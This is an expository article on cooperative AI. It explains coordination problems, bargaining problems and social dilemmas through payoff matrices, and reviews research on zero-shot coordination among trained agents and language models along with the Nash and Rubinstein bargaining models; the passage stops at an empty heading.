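# Coordination Problems, Bargaining Problems and Social Dilemmas in Cooperative AI

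## Games, equilibria and gains from cooperation

Cooperative AI is the part of AI research that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Much of it concerns why agents that would all gain by cooperating often fail to do so, an old puzzle in economics and political science. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, distinguish three kinds of situation where this happens. In coordination problems, the agents' choices may not fit together. In bargaining problems, they may not agree on how to divide the gain. In social dilemmas, each agent does better by leaving the work to the others.

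A single business transaction can take any of these forms. Suppose two firms each use an AI agent to handle orders, and the agents have to exchange data in one of two formats, A or B. Either format works as long as both agents pick the same one. If one sends A and the other reads only B, the order fails, even though the firms' interests don't conflict.

The problem changes if the first firm has built its software around A and the second around B, because whichever format they choose, one firm has to pay for the conversion. Both would still rather share a format than lose the business, but each prefers its own. The agents can fail to agree even though both fully understand the situation, because each may hold out for its own format.

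Or suppose that the format is settled and the messages run through a shared service that somebody has to maintain. Each firm can pay towards the upkeep or leave it to the other. Both prefer a working service to a broken one, yet each saves money by not paying, whatever the other does. The agents no longer need to match formats and, if the costs are equal, have little to bargain over, but neither has a reason to do its part.

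### Reading a payoff matrix

In game theory, a game consists of a set of agents, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. With two agents and two actions each, all of this fits in a small table called the payoff matrix. The matrix below is for the shared service. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on game theory and machine learning, uses the same payoffs to illustrate the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma.

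| | Second firm pays | Second firm does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First firm does not pay** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first firm's agent chooses the row and the second firm's agent chooses the column, each without seeing the other's choice beforehand. The two choices determine a cell, which lists the first firm's payoff and then the second's. The payoffs already account for costs, so higher is better. If the first firm pays and the second does not, the first gets 0 and the second gets 5.

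Working out what an agent has reason to do only requires comparing its own payoffs across outcomes. Adding the first firm's 3 to the second firm's 3 requires the further assumption that the two firms' payoffs are on a common scale. The analysis so far doesn't need that assumption, but it matters a great deal for judging which outcome is best for the group.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. This table is small enough to check every cell. If both firms pay, the first firm's agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by stopping while the other continues, so this is not an equilibrium. If only one firm pays, its agent gets 0 and could get 1 by stopping, so neither of those cells is an equilibrium. If neither firm pays, an agent that starts paying alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so this cell is the game's only equilibrium.

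An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The cell where neither firm pays is not Pareto-optimal, because both firms would do better at 3, 3. The other three cells are, including the two unequal ones. Any move away from 5, 0, for example, would leave the first firm worse off. Pareto-optimality is therefore a weak standard that rules out waste but not unfairness.

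In this game, the only stable outcome is also the only wasteful one. In a game where either data format will do, "both use A" and "both use B" are both equilibria and both Pareto-optimal, so the definitions don't determine which to choose. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. The existence of a Nash equilibrium also doesn't imply that agents will reach it. Garrido-Merchán writes that game theorists treat a solution as a strategy profile consistent with everyone's rationality, while machine learning researchers tend to treat it as a target for an algorithm to reach, and that mixing up the two causes a lot of confusion.

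### How far the agents' interests agree

Games differ in how far the agents want the same thing. In a common-interest game, all agents rank the outcomes identically, as the two firms do when either format will serve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric objectives, not identical ones. Members of a team that wins or loses together come closer to having identical objectives, though even they may care who scores. Humans rarely have exactly the same objectives, but a developer can give several software agents the same goal.

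At the other extreme are constant-sum games, where the payoffs in every cell add up to the same total. Matching pennies is the smallest example. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ, so every cell adds up to zero. (No cell is an equilibrium, because whoever has just lost would rather have shown the other side. The equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with even odds. A strategy can include randomising of this kind, and John Nash proved that once it does, every finite game has at least one equilibrium.)

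Two players have no room to cooperate in a game where their payoffs add up to a fixed total. Cooperation means moving to an outcome that makes at least one agent better off and neither worse off, but in this game whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Every outcome is therefore already Pareto-optimal, and no agreement could benefit both agents. In a game with three players, however, two of them can usually gain together at the third's expense.

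Games between pure common interest and pure conflict are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) considers a standard catalogue of games with two players and two actions each. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 of them, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count doesn't measure how often people actually face each kind of game. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues think pure conflict is rare in the real world too, but they present this as a belief.

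Machine learning researchers have studied pure conflict extensively, with famous results in chess, go and poker. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to roughly sort papers by the kind of game they studied, then compared citations across fields. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work were to work on conflicting-interest games, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. One explanation is that two-player constant-sum games are unusually tractable. An agent that plays its equilibrium strategy in such a game is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever its opponent does, so a developer can build a very strong chess program without knowing anything about the programs it will play against.

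That guarantee no longer holds when agents can gain by cooperating. For example, an agent that handles format A flawlessly gets nothing from a partner that uses format B.

Sorting games by how far interests agree sets apart the version of the data-format story in which either format will do, but it groups the clash over rival formats with the failure to maintain the shared service, since both are mixed-motive. These two differ in whether either side gains by abandoning a deal. Once both agents use format A, neither gains by switching alone, even the one whose firm wanted B, whereas each firm gains by no longer paying for the service once both are paying.

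### Agents, and the people they act for

An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the data-format story, the firms are the principals and the payoffs are theirs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried having AI agents act for principals in *Project Deal*, a one-week classified-ads marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office. It wanted to learn how close the world is to markets in which AI agents represent both parties, and whether stronger models would gain an advantage.

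*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes the setting that matters most for cooperative AI, in which principals train their systems separately and only then release them into a world where they meet. Two companies might, for instance, train agents to negotiate for them without ever discussing how those agents should behave towards each other. Competition gives companies a reason to work this way, and Hammond and colleagues note that worries about commercial secrets could get in the way even of joint safety tests. Each agent then has to deal with an unfamiliar agent using what it learned from other partners.

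When the 2021 paper came out, this was mostly a thought experiment. By 2026 the infrastructure for such meetings exists. The Agent2Agent Protocol is an open standard that Google announced in April 2025 and handed over that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, explains how it works. An agent publishes a machine-readable card listing its skills and the formats it accepts, and another company's agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. The sending agent sees only what comes back, not the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

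How widely companies use the standard is less clear. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and some have it in production. But "support" does not necessarily mean use, and Rijo counts only 5 of 22 AI firms using the standard.

A2A is also a real case similar to the data-format example. Before it existed, developers had to write custom code for every pairing of agents from different companies. Even now, an agent that requests a version of the protocol that the other side does not support gets only an error. AI competitors evidently see the value of matching. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026), a trade-press report from November, describes rivals working together on protocols so that their agents can communicate. A common protocol lets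 agents communicate, but it does not determine what price they should settle on or whether either will keep the agreement.

### What cooperative AI studies

The name "cooperative AI" comes from Dafoe and colleagues, who wrote their paper for a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They define the field by its aim of helping individuals, whether people or machines, "find ways to improve their joint welfare". They did not claim to have discovered the topic. Researchers had worked on systems of several agents for decades, and Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 that they should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. Dafoe and colleagues describe the new field as a bet that people working on scattered parts of the problem would get further with a shared vocabulary.

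"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" groups the skills needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose a car in heavy traffic wants to cross several lanes. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the first driver can commit to moving on rather than staying in the lane. The two drivers might understand each other completely and still get stuck because the first can't make a believable promise.

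Cooperative AI differs from the better-known problem of alignment, which is to make an AI system act according to the values and preferences of its principal. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem because one party, the human, clearly has priority over the other. The central problems of cooperative AI are "horizontal" because they involve several principals whose preferences all count. Cooperative AI also takes those preferences as given, whereas alignment researchers try to get the machine's preferences right.

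Aligning agents with their principals does not ensure that the agents will cooperate. If each agent in the matrix above perfectly serves its own firm and cares about nothing else, each declines to pay, and both firms get 1 when they could have had 3. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may produce disastrous outcomes together. They concede that agents can do less when the principals are bitterly opposed. They also mention a partial solution, which is to let a single agent act for several principals, though that agent still has to weigh one principal's interests against another's.

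### The three kinds of problem

In a coordination problem, several outcomes are stable, and the agents do well only if they make compatible choices. In a bargaining problem, every agent prefers any of several Pareto-optimal agreements to no agreement, but the agents rank those agreements differently. In a social dilemma, agents who follow their individual incentives miss an outcome that would be better for all of them.

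Usage of "coordination" varies. Dafoe and colleagues use vertical and horizontal "coordination problems" to mean something close to cooperation in general, which is much broader than the sense given here.

The three kinds of problem can overlap. Agents in one situation may have to agree on a division and also each be tempted to cheat on whatever they agree. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a "mixed-motive coordination problem", in which the agents disagree about which of the good equilibria to choose. Under this definition, every bargaining problem is also a coordination problem. The firms with rival formats face both, since they disagree about the format but still have to end up with the same one. The firms that don't care which format they use face what the literature calls a pure coordination problem.

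## Coordination problems: several good outcomes, and choices must match

The two firms that can work with either data format face a pure coordination problem, since they only need to match and neither cares which format they share. Suppose a successful exchange is worth 1 to each firm and a failed one is worth nothing:

| | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
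| **First agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, because an agent that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either agent could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching alone. But if both switch at the same time, they swap formats and still mismatch, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

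In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. Suppose the second agent uses A with probability p. The first agent then expects a payoff of p from A and 1 − p from B, so it is willing to randomize only if p is 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the second agent, so both must choose A and B with equal probability. They match half the time, so each expects a payoff of 1/2, compared with 1 in either of the other equilibria. With ten formats, the expected payoff from random choice falls to 1/10.

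Swapping the labels A and B leaves the matrix unchanged, so the payoffs give the agents no reason to choose one over the other. To match reliably, they need something from outside the matrix.

### How agents find a match

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place and couldn't contact each other. Many chose Grand Central Station. Other places would work as well, but the station stands out, and people expect others to notice that too. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point.

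It is hard to explain why choosing a focal point is rational, because each person's best choice depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and so on without end. Julius Schönherr, a philosopher at Peking University, argues that a player may reason from what stands out, but only while suspending judgement about what others believe other people will do.

A group can settle a recurring coordination problem with a convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve a group's coordination problems. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, and they would keep right if everyone else did. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but argues that even a single person can have conventions, which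 coordinate their past and future selves.

A convention can begin by chance. If two agents both happened to use format A last time, that precedent makes A stand out the next time they meet. But precedent doesn't help agents that have never met, or that disagree about which past case the present one resembles.

Agents can also match by watching the same random signal. Suppose both see a coin toss before choosing, and each uses A after heads and B after tails. After heads, the first agent expects its partner to use A, so A yields a payoff of 1 and B yields 0. After tails, the payoffs are reversed. Neither agent gains by ignoring the coin, and they match every time. Traffic lights coordinate drivers in much the same way. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 and called it correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a rule that ties actions to signals, and no agent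 gains by departing from it after seeing its own signal.

In a pure coordination problem, the randomness of a shared coin flip adds nothing, since the rule "always use A" would work just as well. Randomness becomes useful when the agents prefer different outcomes, as in Bach or Stravinsky, where a fair coin can give each agent's favourite an equal chance. The coin only works if the agents already agree on how to read it. If one takes heads to mean A and the other takes it to mean B, they mismatch every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

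### Announcing a choice

The obvious solution is for one agent to say what it is going to do. Economists call such talk "cheap talk" when it costs nothing and binds nobody. That might seem to make it worthless, but in a pure coordination problem an announcement is credible without any enforcement:

1. The first agent announces that it will use A. If the second agent believes this, its best reply is to use A.
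2. If the first agent expects the second to believe it, its own best choice is also A. It therefore has a reason to do what it said.
3. The first agent has no reason to lie. If it were planning to use B, it would want its partner to use B as well, so it would have announced B.

The second step makes the announcement "self-committing" and the third makes it "self-signalling". As Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, explains, the economist Joseph Farrell thought that agents should believe any self-committing statement, whereas Aumann argued that it must be self-signalling too. When interests are identical, the announcement passes both tests. The method also works for larger groups, where one agent can announce its action and the others can follow. (If two agents make different announcements at the same moment, they need a further rule about who gives way.)

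Being able to talk doesn't guarantee that the agents' choices will match. If the second agent treats every message as noise, the first has no reason to choose its words carefully, and both must guess. Lo addresses this by building a shared language into the game, so that each agent knows what the messages mean and knows that the other does too. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin reject both the view that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that cheap talk is never credible. Communication has the best chance of working when the agents' interests are identical. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), Farrell found that talk can't achieve complete coordination in a game with even a small amount of conflict.

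AI agents can exchange a lot of information quickly, so announcements should solve many of their coordination problems. Hammond and colleagues therefore think the most important research concerns situations where agents can't use this ability. Two cars about to collide may have no time to talk. In other cases, sending messages would use too many resources or reveal private information. Agents may also fail to notice that there is anything to coordinate. Even if they talk, they have to connect words to actions in the same way, which is harder if their developers have given them different interfaces to the same tools.

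### The Stag Hunt

Agents can agree on which outcome is best and still fail to reach it because trying for it is risky. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both to catch, or hares, which one can catch alone. A hunter who chooses hares does a little better if the other hunter isn't competing for them.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
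| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched alone would go from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium too, because a hunter who switched alone would go from 2 to 0. (Only the stag equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, so the game falls outside Stastny and colleagues' narrower definition of a coordination problem, which requires several Pareto-optimal equilibria. Some researchers class it as a social dilemma.)

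Suppose the first hunter thinks the second will hunt stag with probability q. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4q. Hunting hare gives 3 with probability q and 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2 + q. Stag is better only if 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means q must be above 2/3. A hunter who is only 60% sure that the other will hunt stag should hunt hare, even though both would rather share a stag.

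The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the shared stag were worth 10 to each hunter, stag would be the better choice whenever q was above 2/9. Coordinating on stag is harder in larger groups. Suppose that a successful hunt needs all ten hunters in a group, that the payoffs for success and failure are the original ones, and that each hunter hunts stag with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that a hunter's nine partners all hunt stag is about 0.63, which is below 2/3, so each hunter should hunt hare even though each partner is very reliable.

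The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two criteria for comparing equilibria, which conflict here. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Risk dominance concerns which equilibrium is safer when players are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant.

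Another way to reach the same answer is to compare how much a player would lose by switching away from each equilibrium while the other player stays. The loss is 1 for stag and 2 for hare. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 for stag and 4 for hare, and the equilibrium with the larger product, here hare, is risk-dominant. This method also works when the two players' payoffs differ.

It isn't clear whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should take priority. Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, but Harsanyi later developed a theory that relied on risk dominance instead.

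Aumann's and Farrell's tests give different answers about announcements in the Stag Hunt. By Farrell's test, the listener should believe "I'll hunt stag" because it is self-committing, meaning that a hunter who expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise. By Aumann's test, the statement carries no information, because a hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare would also say it. That hunter gets 3 instead of 2 if the other hunts stag.

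### Coordinating with a stranger

Conventions help agents that share them but can cause trouble between agents that learned different ones. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in simulated driving by tuning two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, on different rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One learned the American convention of moving to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of moving to the left. GPT-4 Vision, which can process images, described each scene to both models, and each then chose an action. The tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models.

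The researchers deliberately chose rules that clash, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real cars would get in each other's way. But the training that taught each model its local rule also made the pair fail. Cars from the same company can also fail to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 video of this happening with two self-driving Waymo cars.

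Researchers call the general problem zero-shot coordination, because the agents have to succeed without practicing together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which training method several designers should agree to use if they will build agents separately, for games they can't foresee. The designers can agree on a method, but not on the strategies it produces.

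The standard method in machine learning is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. In a coordination problem, self-play can find an excellent equilibrium, but chance events during training determine which one. Researchers detect this by comparing the self-play score, earned by agents from the same training run, with the cross-play score, earned by agents from separate runs. A much higher self-play score means that the agents depend on conventions that only their training partners share.

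Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers, and both get a point if they pick the same one. With nothing to distinguish the levers, each can only pick at random, for an expected payoff of 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1, picking at random among the nine has an expected payoff of 1/9, or about 0.11, so strangers should both choose the lever that pays 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play instead settle on one of the levers worth 1. They score perfectly with each other but fail with partners from other training runs.

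Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed, changes the training so that such arbitrary choices are no longer worthwhile. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that don't change the payoffs, such as swapping any two of the nine equal levers. During training, the program shuffles the labels at random for each agent. An agent that always picks the third lever now matches its partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is unique, so shuffling leaves it where it was. Self-play maximises the joint payoff J(π₁, π₂) over pairs of strategies, while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the symmetries φ.

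The harder test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited supply of hints about colour or number and try to play cards in the right order, scoring up to 25 points. Since the colours are interchangeable, other-play shuffles them. Hu and colleagues added other-play to two versions of a strong existing training method. One version also trained agents to predict which of their own cards were playable.

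| Training in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Existing method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Existing method with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Existing method with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would not know that the first method's agents were nearly useless with partners they had not trained with. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

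Other-play also helped when agents played with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The trial was small and none of the players were experts, but the other-play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck and worse in 3.

Other-play has two well-known weaknesses. Someone has to identify the symmetries, which is easy for card colours but not for most real situations. It can also produce incompatible strategies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds, where each agent sees what the other picked in the first round. If they matched, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either plan is optimal under other-play, but an agent that repeats will mismatch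 with one that switches. Most people would probably treat the first match as a precedent and repeat it, but the payoffs don't favour repeating over switching.

### Recent progress

Much of the later work has trained agents with a wide variety of partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this often fails to prepare agents for new partners. They instead create many virtual versions of the game by blocking some of its states. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) point out that methods like other-play prevent bad conventions without giving agents anything to coordinate on. They train agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects, which then work much like Schelling's focal points. Both groups report better coordination with unfamiliar partners.

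Another worry was that cross-play tests are too easy, because researchers usually run the same code several times from different random starting points, whereas real developers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the code behind other-play and compared the 11 versions that produced competent agents. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports the usual test, but only for one method in one game.

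People still use some conventions that trained agents don't. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often plays in Hanabi would fail if players relied only on the literal content of hints. People failed 26 percentage points less often than that, and the most convention-reliant agents in the comparison failed about 22 points less often. Most of the difference between people and agents came from hints that touch one card but are about another, which people used far more successfully. Those same agents outscored the average human game by 24.16 to 18.52, so general skill doesn't explain the difference. The result doesn't describe people in general, because the human games came from an online community that teaches its members conventions.

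Language models are trained on much of what people have written, so they may share many focal points. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found similar coordination rates, from 0.62 to 0.85, across 25 models. But its games included repeated rounds, so partners could also have coordinated by building on precedent.

Hayler and colleagues tested what happens without one. In their simplest game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. Removing the wall guarantees the pair a net 5 points. If Bob is going to guess, relying on the light is better only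 if he has more than a 3/4 chance of reading it correctly. That is hard to expect of a stranger, since "on" could equally well mean either animal.

Models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often relied on the light anyway. In one failed game, Gemini, playing Alice, noted in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. Alphabetical order was a popular tie-breaker among models that wrote programs to play the game, but it depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), the reverse of the English order.

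Hammond and colleagues suggested that systems built from the same model might find it easier to reason about each other. But in this game, telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, because it now relied on a shared convention that didn't exist.

A short written principle against relying on arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game, and the models consistently removed the wall. But the principle sometimes made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

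Newer models have done much better on harder games when given time to experiment. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that would play well with independently written partners. Each model had up to two hours to test its program against itself and revise it, and separate runs received differently worded instructions. One test used a layout of the kitchen game Overcooked V2 in which partners have to establish a convention during play. Other-play agents scored 175 with their own training partners and −11 with others. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218 in the corresponding pairings. The best models also beat earlier methods at Yokai, and programs written by different companies' models worked well together.

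More capable models generally wrote better programs, which fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will tend to diminish as AI improves. But capability doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that beat every earlier method in Overcooked V2, but it removed the wall in the cat and dog game far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The chance to test and revise programs also seems to matter a great deal, and Chirra and colleagues found that results were less consistent without it.

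They also acknowledge that the models may benefit from shared knowledge acquired in training. Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 layouts but still outperformed the earlier methods on all of them. This doesn't rule out a role for shared background knowledge, which people also rely on when they coordinate with strangers.

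In Hanabi, the programs still scored below the best specially trained agents when playing with their own kind. But Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points with a bot that follows the conventions of a human playing community, compared with at most 5.56 for the specially trained agents. When Chirra and colleagues gave the model a written description of those conventions, its score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot gets when playing with itself.

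## Bargaining problems: agreeing how to divide a gain

Knowing a partner's conventions is enough to coordinate only if neither side cares which convention they follow. The firms that built their software around rival data formats each prefer their own format, so they have reason to bargain over which one to use.

The standard description of such situations comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Two people bargain, on this account, when they can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gives every item a value to each of them. The pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. These are three of the trades they could make:

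| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, whip, bat | Pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 |
| Book, whip, bat, ball | Pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 |
| Book, whip, bat, ball | Pen, toy | 6 | 7 |

All three trades are Pareto-optimal, and Bill and Jack both prefer any of them to keeping what they have, but Bill likes the first best and Jack likes the last best.

Nash reduces a bargaining problem to the set of payoff pairs that two people can reach by agreement, plus a disagreement point, the pair they get if they don't agree. For Bill and Jack, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Nash also lets them agree to a lottery. For example, tossing a coin between the first trade and the third gives Bill an expected gain of 10 and Jack 5.5. Any weighted average of two reachable pairs is therefore reachable too, which makes the set convex (it has no holes or dents).

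The disagreement point matters because nobody will accept less than they can get without a deal. If a neighbour offered Bill a swap worth a gain of 13, only the first of the three trades would still interest him. Bargainers can also try to make disagreement worse for the other side, and Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cover threats.

Nash's solution is the trade that maximizes the product of the two bargainers' gains, here 12 × 5 = 60. He derived it from a few axioms about what makes an agreement reasonable. He also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Two such people would agree, so the theory describes the outcome bargaining should reach but not how it breaks down.

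### From a set of agreements to a game

To study breakdown, one has to say what each agent can do. Stastny and colleagues' definition does this by treating a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents rank differently. The usual example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Stastny and colleagues give it payoffs that also suit the firms with rival formats:

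| | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching cells are equilibria. In the third equilibrium, each agent uses its own firm's format with probability 3/5. They then match only 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get from agreeing on the other firm's format. Announcements help less than in a pure coordination problem, because each agent can announce its own favourite and wait for the other to give in.

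This game contains a bargaining problem of Nash's kind. The two matching outcomes and the lotteries between them are the possible agreements, and a mismatch is the disagreement point. The two definitions differ over enforcement, however. The firms that share a service each save money by not paying for it. If a court would enforce whatever they signed, they could agree that both always pay, for payoffs of 3 each, or that the first firm may skip one payment in five, for expected payoffs of 3.4 and 2.4. Both deals give each firm more than the 1 it gets otherwise, so the firms have a bargaining problem in Nash's sense. Without a court or repeated dealings, neither deal is an equilibrium, so the firms have no bargaining problem in Stastny and colleagues' sense.

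### The demand game

The Nash demand game, which goes back to Nash's 1953 paper, reduces bargaining to a single move. Two agents can share 10 units, and each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose one agent demands 7 and the other demands 3. Either agent would get nothing if it asked for more, because the total would exceed 10, and would get less if it asked for less. So 7 and 3 is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10, including 10 and 0.

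The game also has an equilibrium in which both agents demand all 10 and get nothing. If one agent lowered its demand to 5, the demands would still total 15, more than the 10 available. An agent could secure a deal alone only by demanding nothing, and it would still get nothing. This equilibrium is fragile, because an agent that saw any chance of the other asking for less would do better to lower its own demand.

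An agent that is unsure what the other will demand has to weigh a larger share against a higher chance of getting anything. If it knows that the other will demand either 5 or 6 of the 10 units, demanding 4 guarantees it 4 units. Demanding 5 is better on average only if the probability that the other demands 5 is above 4/5. The agents may therefore leave some units unclaimed if both are cautious, or get nothing if both are bold.

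### Taking turns to make offers

Real bargainers can usually make another offer after a refusal. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models this with two players dividing a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They continue until one of them accepts.

A share is worth less to a player the later it arrives. In the best-known version, each player's discount factor is the value today of one unit received a round later. Suppose it is 0.9 for both, and let x be the share a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and can keep the rest, so x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 0.526. The first proposer offers about 0.474, and the other player accepts at once.

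With different discount factors, d₁ for the first proposer and d₂ for the other player, the same reasoning gives two equations. The first proposer keeps x = 1 − d₂y, where y is what the second player could keep as proposer, and y = 1 − d₁x. Solving them gives the first proposer

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

If d₁ is 0.9 and d₂ is 0.8, the more patient player gets 0.714 by proposing first. If the less patient player proposes first instead, that player gets only 0.357, so patience matters more here than going first.

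Rubinstein gets a single answer, where the demand game has many, because of the model's assumptions. Both players know the size of the pie, the order of moves and how much each loses by waiting. Rubinstein also uses a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which players never rely on threats they wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. Even if a responder vows to refuse anything below 0.9, the proposer expects them to accept 0.474 rather than wait.

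The answer is sensitive to these assumptions. If each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, and the first proposer loses even slightly less, the first proposer gets the whole pie. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on a further game, as when a union decides each week whether to strike while talks continue. There can then be many equilibria again. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, but committing slightly reduces a player's payoff. As that reduction shrinks and the number of possible rounds grows, the second mover gains the advantage. With discount factors of 0.9, the first proposer then gets 0.474 of the pie.

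When both players become very patient, Rubinstein's outcome approaches Nash's solution. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) cite this result to support making Nash's solution a target for AI negotiators. They argue that systems trained on records of human negotiations pick up people's habits, such as accepting an early offer when a better deal for both sides was available.

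### Incompatible commitments

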